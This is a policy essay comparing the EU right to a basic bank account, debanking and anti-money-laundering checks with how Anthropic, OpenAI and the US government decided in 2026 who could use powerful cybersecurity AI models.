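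Account holders must be able to pay money in, withdraw cash, make transfers, set up direct debits and pay by card, where the bank offers those services to its other customers. The account must be free or carry a reasonable fee, and the bank can't require the customer to buy anything else to get it. A country may require every bank to offer these accounts, or only enough banks to reach everyone.

Only individuals have this right. The European Union gives it to consumers, defined as natural persons acting outside their "trade, business, craft or profession", so our twelve-person firm would have no claim to the account it has just applied for. If a law on AI access copied that definition, it would protect people who use chat apps but not companies that buy through the API, as Windsurf did.

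The directive limits a bank's reasons for refusing. A bank must refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Countries may also let banks refuse someone who already has a suitable account in the same country, unless that account is about to close, and a bank can rely on the applicant's signed statement about this. Any other grounds that countries add in national law must be limited, specific and aimed at preventing abuse or steering people towards a free account. Several countries have added such grounds, and some ask applicants for evidence that they haven't committed fraud or other crimes, according to the European Commission's *Application of Directive 2014/92/EU* (2023).

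A bank has ten business days from receiving a complete application to open the account or refuse. If it refuses on any of these grounds, it must immediately give the applicant the specific reason, in writing and free of charge. It must also explain how to complain and give contact details for the regulator and for a body that settles disputes out of court. However, the bank must withhold the reason if disclosing it would be contrary to national security, public policy or the money-laundering rules.

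Closing an account is harder still. The bank may do it if the customer deliberately used the account for illegal purposes, lied to get it, no longer lives legally in the EU, opened a second account, or made no transactions for over two years. Countries can add limited grounds here too. The bank can close the account immediately for lying or deliberate illegal use, but otherwise must give the customer at least two months' notice with reasons. Requiring deliberate illegal use sets a much higher bar than Anthropic's usage policy, under which suspicion is enough.

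### How the right has worked in practice

The European Commission's *Rapport de la Commission rassemblant les données relatives aux comptes de paiement* (2025) reports nearly two million basic accounts opened in 2023 and 24,545 refusals, a refusal rate of 1.2 per cent.

That average understates refusals, because Romania and Greece supplied more than half of the accounts and both countries' totals include ordinary accounts. Without them, the refusal rate is about 2.5 per cent. Rates vary widely between countries, with 16.7 per cent in Spain and 15.1 per cent in France. France reported no refusals before 2021, probably because of how it counted them. The Commission warns that countries' data are too patchy to compare with confidence.

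Governments reported that banks refused accounts mainly because of anti-money-laundering and know-your-customer requirements, an existing account, problems with documents, residence outside the EU, or a bad history with the bank. The directive doesn't list a bad history as a ground for refusal, so a bank can lawfully refuse on that basis only where national law has added it.

The figures also leave out people who never formally applied. To find out what happens to them, Finance Watch, a campaign group on financial regulation, sent mystery shoppers to banks in Spain, Germany and Romania in late 2023, posing as people such as a homeless young German, a Romanian pensioner and a Ukrainian refugee. *Breaking down barriers to basic payment accounts* (Norwood, 2024) reports that banks offered the basic account without being asked 48 per cent of the time in Spain, 53 per cent in Germany and 31 per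 cent in Romania. German banks nearly always offered it when the shopper asked for it by name, but that only helps people who know it exists.

Some branches asked for documents that the intended customers couldn't have. Spanish banks wanted a work contract in 27 per cent of cases and proof of address in 53 per cent. One German branch told a shopper posing as an Iranian with temporary residence that he couldn't have a basic account because he was unemployed, and sent him to another bank. Basic accounts in Germany cost between €58.80 and €143.40 a year, sometimes more than a standard account. The study covers only 53 cases, and Finance Watch was campaigning for changes to the directive, so the percentages are rough. But it's hard to see how refusing someone an account for being unemployed could be lawful under the directive, and such a case might not appear in the refusal statistics.

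Rejected applicants need to know the reason in order to dispute it through the complaint procedure, and banks are supposed to give one. The European Commission found that this "often does not happen", because money-laundering law forbids banks to tip off a customer they suspect. The ban makes sense for actual launderers, but an asylum seeker with the wrong kind of identity document also gets no explanation, and can't know whether a better document would have solved the problem. The directive's preamble warns banks not to use money-laundering rules as a pretext for rejecting unprofitable customers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a bank is doing this when it can't explain its decision.

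As a partial remedy, the Commission has proposed making banks record why they turn someone away, so that supervisors can check whether they are being too strict. That seems like a good idea for AI too. A provider might have sound reasons not to tell an attacker which signal gave him away, but it could still tell a regulator.

In a survey of activists who had fled abroad, ECNL (2026), a centre for non-profit law, found that 27 per cent had difficulty opening a personal account and 52 per cent had difficulty opening one for their organisation. The legal right to an account may partly explain the difference, but organisations are also more complicated to check. For individuals, the main obstacle was their legal status in the host country.

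It is unclear whether the directive has reduced the number of people without accounts. The average share of people with an account across EU countries had reached 95 per cent by 2021, but many countries already had near-universal coverage or similar schemes when the directive came in. The EBA Banking Stakeholder Group's *BSG Own Initiative Paper on Access to Banking Services* (2025) says that the share without an account still ranges from almost zero to around 30 per cent, depending on the country. By then the Commission hadn't proposed revising the directive.

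Norwood's proposed solution is much like India's. People without proper documents would get an account with limits on cash deposits and transfers, and the bank would monitor it more closely. This makes more sense than the current arrangement, in which a bank that can't verify someone has little choice but to refuse them.

### De-risking and debanking

De-risking means dropping whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. A basic account might bring in €60 a year, and a single manual review could use that up. Banks also usually pay nothing for wrongly rejecting an honest customer, but can face huge penalties for letting a launderer through. HSBC paid American authorities about $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug cartels had moved money through it.

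Barclays decided in 2013 to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order keeping its account open, but it had to rely on competition law because it had no general right to a bank account.

Banks also avoid customers for reasons other than crime. The European Commission describes Europeans with dual American nationality who struggled to open accounts because a US tax law imposes extra reporting duties on foreign banks with American customers. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, has told banks that a risk-based approach doesn't require them to refuse entire categories of customers. Even so, O'Donoghue's *Debanking is a 'top 3' issue for EU consumers, EBA says* reports that the EBA ranked unwarranted de-risking as the third most important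 problem for EU consumers, after fraud and debt.

In the United States the argument has been more about politics. Conservatives, gun makers, oil companies and cryptocurrency firms have complained of "debanking", saying banks dropped them because of their views or their business. Some also blame regulators, who could criticise a bank for "reputation risk", the danger that an unpopular customer would damage its name.

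The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to stop this with a fair access rule for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The rule would have required these banks to make any service they offered available to all customers in the communities they served, and to decide by "quantitative, impartial, risk-based standards" (RegReport, 2021). A bank could still have turned a customer down if such an assessment supported it. The OCC said the rule would put into law more than a decade of its own guidance, under which banks should assess customers individually rather than reject whole classes of them (OCC, 2021).

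The OCC finalised its fair access rule on 14 January 2021, the acting comptroller's last day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Fair Access to Financial Services* (2021). It had proposed the rule less than two months earlier, and finalised it that quickly despite receiving more than 35,000 comments. Two weeks later, under the new Biden administration, the OCC paused publication, and the rule never took effect.

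The rule was closer to common carriage than anything else in American banking. Its supporters reasonably argued that a bank should look at the actual customer. The case against it is also strong, because banks judge many risks that are hard to quantify, such as whether an industry will face lawsuits or whether a customer is being honest. A bank that had to justify each refusal with figures might take on customers it had good reason to distrust, or write standards that happened to exclude the same people as before. An AI provider that had to justify every refusal by formula would have similar trouble, since people who want to misuse a model can learn the formula.

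President Trump returned to the subject in August 2025 with an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. As quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, it told regulators to remove reputation risk "or equivalent concepts" from their guidance and manuals wherever these could lead to politicised or unlawful debanking. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) made this binding in their *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Its main effect, according to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), is that the two agencies may no longer criticise a bank or act against it over reputation risk.

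This rule binds the regulators and not the banks. A bank can no longer say that its supervisor made it drop a gun shop, but it can still drop the gun shop, and the owner gets no right to an account. (Florida and Tennessee have passed fair-access laws of their own.)

In October 2026, the OCC reported on the nine largest national banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services over customers' beliefs or lawful business. These included restrictions on sectors such as coal, oil and gas, and firearms, and broad reputation-risk policies without clear standards.

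Comptroller Jonathan Gould called this "irrefutable evidence" that banks had debanked and discriminated against customers. CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* (2026) has a similar headline. But a policy that may have led to refusals is weaker evidence than a count of people refused. The type of policy also matters, since many people would defend a bank's decision not to lend to new coal mines, but not its decision to close someone's current account over his religion. The report is more convincing as evidence that large companies with wide discretion write vague exclusion rules, which is also the worry about AI providers.

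### Do the checks catch criminals?

This exclusion would be easier to accept if the checks clearly stopped crime. The best-known test is *Global Shell Games* (2014), a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. It measured how easily someone could buy an untraceable shell company, which has no real business and can hide who owns the money passing through it.

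The researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies, sending over 7,400 emails across 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their customers much as banks do. Some emails mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, some came from customers who looked like a corruption or terrorism risk, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers chose at random which firm got which email, so differences in the replies should be due to the wording.

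Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Mentioning the rules and penalties made no difference, but offering a premium made firms much less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Many firms took little notice of obvious warning signs, which a risk-based approach is supposed to catch.

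The researchers tested company formation agents, not banks, and they stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Even so, banks often rely on records these agents created to identify a company's beneficial owner. Congress tried to close the gap in 2021 by requiring American companies to report their real owners to the government, but the Treasury exempted them in March 2025.

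Several estimates suggest that the anti-money-laundering system catches little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that it caught under 1 per cent of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2 per cent. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU froze or seized 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1 per cent. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concluded that the policy affected less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that compliance cost over a hundred times as much as authorities recovered.

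Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so these percentages all rest on a guess. They also leave out criminals who were deterred from using banks, such as a drug dealer who keeps his cash under the floor, and investigations that succeeded because a bank had kept good records. They therefore don't show that KYC catches 1 per cent of criminals, but they do rule out the claim that it keeps most dirty money out of banks. Europol also found in 2017 that investigators followed up only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports in the EU.

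I expect the lesson about intermediaries to carry over best to AI. Identity checks are only as good as the least careful firm that can sell access, and the customers most worth catching will look for that firm. In AI, that firm could be a reseller or a small app built on someone else's API.

### Proposals to extend KYC to computing and AI

Many developers rent the computing power to train their models from cloud companies. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the most detailed early proposal for vetting these customers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that the US government should make cloud companies check customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model.

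Under their scheme, the government and industry would first agree on a threshold of computing power that exempts ordinary customers from the checks. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. In BlueDot Impact's outline, one example of what might count as suspicious is a developer using far more computing power than its stated project needs. The government could also get the power to have a developer's service cut off if it broke the rules. It would need staff to run and enforce the scheme, and other countries would have to adopt something similar, or customers could rent computing power abroad.

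Egan and Heim saw this as an improvement on export controls for AI chips, because a cloud company can stop service at any time, while nobody can recall a chip that has been sold. The threshold is the weak point because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so Egan and Heim wanted it to be adjustable. The government would also learn little from the scheme about people who only use a finished model, since using a model takes far less computing power than training one.

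A January 2021 US executive order told the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to check the identities of their foreign customers, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a reporting requirement for large training runs, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both.

Cloud companies would have had to collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and contact information, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to file a report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyber attacks. The department could have exempted companies that ran a good enough programme against abuse.

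The proposed rule was aimed at foreign customers, but cloud companies would have had to ask every customer for paperwork to find out which ones were foreign. The Commerce Department hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting requirement, but the 2021 order, which Trump had signed himself, still authorised the identity checks.

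Later proposals would apply KYC to the users of AI models, and BlueDot Impact's version closely follows the steps banks take. An AI company would verify a customer's identity with a document or photograph, ask what the customer wants to do, and request evidence of responsible use. It would then build a risk profile, monitor inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns, and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. BlueDot would apply these measures only to harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity or synthetic biology. Some AI companies have since set up their own identity checks for their strongest cyber tools.

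The outline leaves out the search for the beneficial owner. That search would matter for API customers, since a shell company can pass an identity check as easily as a real one if nobody asks who is behind it. A bank sees how much its customers pay and to whom, but an AI company would see what they write, so its monitoring would be more intrusive.

Unlike bank KYC, BlueDot's proposal has an end point. Checks would give society time to adapt to a new capability, and once the capability was no longer dangerous, the company could offer it to everyone. BlueDot doesn't specify who would decide when that point had been reached.

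These proposals would adopt banks' customer checks without giving customers a right to an account. None of them would give a rejected customer a deadline, a written reason or a way to complain. If a government fined AI providers for serving customers they should have rejected, but did nothing when they turned away legitimate ones, providers would have the same reason banks have now to drop small or awkward customers.

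## How do AI companies decide who gets their strongest capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic already vet customers who want their strongest cybersecurity capabilities, much as banks vet theirs. Each company wrote its own rules and can change them, and neither promises to accept everyone who qualifies.

### How the programmes began

OpenAI moved first, starting a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Its filters for catching attackers had also been blocking honest security work, so the pilot relaxed them for customers who proved their identity. Individuals went through an automated check. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could express interest in a programme that OpenAI called invite-only.

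Two months later Anthropic started with a much smaller group. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was exceptionally good at breaking into software, and had used it to find thousands of serious flaws within weeks. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

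In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Because this test measures importance, our twelve-person code-review firm would fail however honest it was.

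OpenAI presented itself as the more open of the two. A week after Glasswing began, it said it would expand its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But the contrast was smaller than the quotation suggests, because GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

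OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what customers gain from vetting. In its first example, a user asks for a working demonstration attack on a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and may offer something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted customer, the same model writes and tests the attack. When the user then asks to try the attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted customer, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tries it on a local copy. OpenAI said at the time that the Cyber model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so its customers were mostly getting permission to do more rather than a stronger model.

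That had changed by November, when OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model that the company called a major leap in security research. Vetted users now get a better model as well as fewer refusals.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its ordinary models for approved security teams. In October, Anthropic announced that the program would have three tiers, each including the Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company acknowledges that the filters on its ordinary models block most cyber work, so security professionals have reason to apply.

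The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals with a paid plan can apply. An individual needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work, and organisations attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, organisations will need phishing-resistant authentication, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The tier has no default limit on the number of users, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

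Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's consent, including penetration testers, whom companies hire to break in and report how they did it. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must run background checks on staff. The required evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a recent client reference or redacted report. A company's internal team has to show that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says that high demand is slowing reviews.

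The route for smaller firms is the most thoughtful part of the scheme because it gives a firm without a well-known name a specific list of documents to collect. But Anthropic says that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval, which makes the list much less useful to an applicant deciding whether to pay for two certifications.

Specialized Access, the top tier, covers tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do in the Red Team tier. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, since most operators only need to defend theirs. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time. Its published rules don't specify whether the government can veto an applicant. Anthropic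 says Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for current models. It is also working with the government to widen eligibility in the US and abroad.

Some acts stay forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is malicious. Filters may also block approved users' legitimate work.

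All members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets the default retention period at 30 days. Organisations with an existing exemption can keep it, and Anthropic plans a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Retention is like a bank monitoring an account, except that our firm would be handing over its customers' source code.

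The firm's prospects have improved since October, when Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for security products. By early December, Anthropic was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and it aimed to decide in about a week. The firm would first need Defense Access for itself. Its code-review report fits the description fairly well, though the working attack it wants to include as proof may not. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but exploit development belongs to Red Team Access, and Anthropic lists no way to build that tier into a product.

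A refused applicant keeps the general models and any lower tier it qualifies for, and can reapply after seven days. The company promises an email with a decision or a request for more information, but doesn't promise reasons. In October Anthropic listed general factors that might count against an organisation, including a main business outside defence, an identity that the company can't confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could force the customer to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A security company that works mainly for police forces may therefore face more doubt than one that works for banks, even if both do the same tests.

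### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI renamed its programme Daybreak and, in August 2026, divided it into Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Customers without approval use the Standard level, which has the normal safeguards but still allows tasks such as secure code review and patching.

Blue customers get fewer refusals on some of OpenAI's general models for work such as malware analysis and sorting reported flaws by urgency. By the end of November, these included GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but generally not GPT-6 Astra or any GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 model. A defender who has passed every Blue check therefore faces the same filters on the newest model as an unvetted customer.

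Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. It reduces refusals on the newest general models and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires both Red and a separate approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because of how it could be misused. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception.

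Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and pass an identity check. They also have to turn on stricter account security and buy a hardware security key, a small device that proves to the website that its owner is signing in. These security measures make sense because a thief who takes over a vetted account also bypasses the vetting. OpenAI required existing members to meet these conditions by 1 October 2026.

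According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, and then Persona, an identity-checking company, emails the organisation's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and announces a decision, but it gives no deadline. OpenAI says it considers identity and trust, risk, intended use, and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

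The last of these is an odd criterion to apply to customers because it concerns how much good they would do, while identity, risk and purpose all bear on whether they might do harm. A carrier couldn't refuse a parcel because other people's parcels were more useful to society. The criterion is defensible as a way to ration something scarce, and Glasswing worked in much the same way. But it also means that a harmless applicant can be turned down because their work isn't considered important enough.

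Someone who fails the check can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. After correcting a technical problem in its own verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and told their owners to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

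Firms that want to use Daybreak in something they sell, as ours does, must go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI also offers subsidised credits to non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

### Biology, ordinary accounts and foreign owners

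Vetting has gone furthest in cybersecurity, but the companies also restrict biology capabilities, because knowledge that helps design a drug can also help make a weapon. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a less restricted version for vetted institutions doing work such as biodefence. Researchers can apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a vetted penetration tester gets the same biology filters as anyone else.

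Those filters may have little effect on most scientists' work. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of scientific research tasks carried out by AI agents, Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. It attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But an average over many kinds of science is a poor guide to the effect on a virologist, whose daily work may fall within the areas the filters cover.

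Google took a similar approach in April 2025 with Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model that it offered free to selected organisations, professionals and charities for research.

Some customers also face identity checks even for ordinary uses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required developers to provide a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models through its API, including some sold for general use. One ID can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. On ChatGPT, the company estimates whether a user is under 18 and lets adults it misjudges prove their age. Adults who can't or won't do so keep access to a more restricted service.

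The bluntest exclusions are by country. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of places where they offer their services, and China is on neither. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. The Daybreak programme is available in even fewer places, and OpenAI says it can't approve accounts elsewhere.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the companies themselves operate. It argued that governments in those regions could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

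Suppose a Chinese group owned the holding company that has 40 per cent of our code-review firm. The firm would stay under Anthropic's ownership limit. If one founder then sold his 30 per cent to the same group, its stake would rise to 70 per cent and the firm would lose its account, even though its staff, product and customers had not changed. A bank that found the same owner might still accept the firm as a customer. Anthropic's rule rests on a presumption about what a foreign government might do. That is a reasonable basis for restricting a model that can break into power grids, but a weaker one for refusing someone help with a spreadsheet.

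### How far this is from a duty to serve

Both programmes fall well short of Europe's right to a basic bank account.

| | Basic bank account in the EU | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Law limits the grounds for refusal | Evidence listed by tier, but meeting it doesn't guarantee approval | Exact security rules for individuals; otherwise broad factors |
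| Deadline | Ten business days | Targets of two days and two weeks; none for the top tier | None published |
| Reasons for refusal | In writing, unless secrecy rules forbid it | General factors only | Support can't give details of the checks |
| Appeal | Regulator or out-of-court body | Reapply after seven days | Retry if offered; Support can't override |
| Withdrawing access | Limited grounds, usually two months' notice | Any time, if the company sees activity that violates its policies | If security or eligibility lapses; no notice period published |

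Anthropic comes closer to the bank rules than OpenAI does. Its two-day target is shorter than any deadline European law sets for banks, and applicants can see in advance what evidence to provide. But customers can't enforce any of this, so an applicant whose review takes three months can only wait.

Anthropic's terms for withdrawing access have become slightly better for customers. In October the company said only that it "may review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". Its December wording keeps "sole discretion" but ties it to activity that violates the company's policies. Anthropic still decides what counts as a violation, with no outside review, and a customer who has built a service on the access could lose it the same day.

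Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal when applicants don't know why they were rejected. An applicant can correct a mismatched registration number in a week, but one whom the company distrusts because of a client will be rejected again and may not find out why.

### The companies' case for choosing

Anthropic's main argument is that other AI companies will soon catch up. In June it expected many of them to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, a provider can't keep the capability from attackers for long, and can at most control who gets it first. If the first users maintain operating systems and web browsers, their repairs protect everyone who uses that software, including applicants who never got access. This is a strong reason to serve Apple before our firm, but only for a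 limited time. Anthropic's forecast has other companies catching up by some point between December 2026 and June 2027, and once attackers have equivalent models, restricting access to a short list of defenders mostly hurts defenders.

Anthropic also argues that its filters weren't good enough to allow wider access. A filter has to stop attacks without blocking repairs, and to the company's knowledge no AI developer had built one that was strong and precise enough. Until one exists, a provider can give everyone a model that refuses too much and a few people one that refuses less. Anthropic did this in June, when it released Fable 5 for general use. It never described the short list of users as permanent, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

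In August, Anthropic extended the use of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders by putting it behind its code-scanning product, so that business customers could have it check their own software without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less to work with. The argument is a good one, and it weakens the case for turning away small firms altogether, since a provider that distrusts a customer can still offer the results.

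OpenAI puts more weight on knowing the customer. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that broad access to general models can coexist with tighter control of riskier capabilities if the company has stronger verification and can see how customers use them. OpenAI therefore warned that permissive models might come with limits where it has less view of their use, such as when it doesn't retain a customer's data or when requests arrive through someone else's platform. It also wants to release models in small steps and learn from each one, which would be harder under a fixed legal duty to admit everyone on day one.

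Both companies could also argue that nobody else knows their models well enough to set the rules. The Cyber Verification Program went from one tier to three within six months, and a regulator would have struggled to keep up.

OpenAI's statement of principle goes further towards a right of access than its terms do. It said in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" that avoid arbitrary decisions about who gets access, and that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A company with such criteria could publish them and tell rejected applicants which one they failed, sharing only the most sensitive signals with a regulator instead. None of the arguments about timing, filters or monitoring requires a provider to hide its reasons from an honest applicant.

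Access decisions also affect competition, which the companies say less about. For decades security firms competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now compete on access to models as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest, were Glasswing partners from the first day, and a smaller rival without Mythos had to compete with them for the same clients. Anthropic also gave the model to Google, which sells a competing one, so it wasn't simply favouring its friends. It had sound reasons, unrelated to competition, for choosing large, important organisations first, but the smaller rival would still have lost ground.

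## What happened when the US government chose who could use the models?

For about four weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government helped decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners and asked OpenAI to delay a public launch. For part of that time, only a short list of organisations could use some models.

### From voluntary review to a shutdown

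The government had begun with a milder measure, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It asked developers to submit their most advanced models for a cybersecurity review. The review could start up to 30 days before a developer released a model to "other trusted partners", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would run classified tests to determine which models the scheme covered. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

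Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. British and American government testers had already spent weeks probing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a weakness in them, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered people abroad, people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

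Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot. Anthropic's older models kept working. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so our twelve-person code-review firm could probably have switched back to an older model without much trouble. A firm that had spent a year building on Fable 5 would have faced much more disruption.

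Allied governments had more to lose. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option". Some Europeans suspected Washington of testing a "kill switch" on them. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, rejects that interpretation. Christakis thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, whether or not it was handled well.

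### Access by approved list

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, and an annex to his letter listed them, all American. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the listed organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff, according to the terms quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The government had barred foreigners as a class two weeks earlier, but now let them use the model if officials trusted their employer.

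Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone, although it was the version with more safeguards. The more dangerous model came back first, presumably because it had few enough customers for officials to approve by name, which nobody could do for a product on general sale.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day, in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Bloomberg reported that there were about 20 partners, according to The Stack, and that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI's announcement mentions sharing the names but not government approval. OpenAI added that it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

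Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate dispute, and some people saw the June order as more punishment. Lee (2026) points out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that before GPT-5.6, nobody knew whether the government was singling Anthropic out or starting a policy for the whole industry. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that the Anthropic order was at least partly the start of a wider policy. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July.

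Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, coordinate with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious use. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

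The settlement had drawbacks for customers. Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Our firm uses the model mostly for coding, so it got back a slightly worse version of Fable 5, after a negotiation it had no part in.

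### Did rival models pose the same risk?

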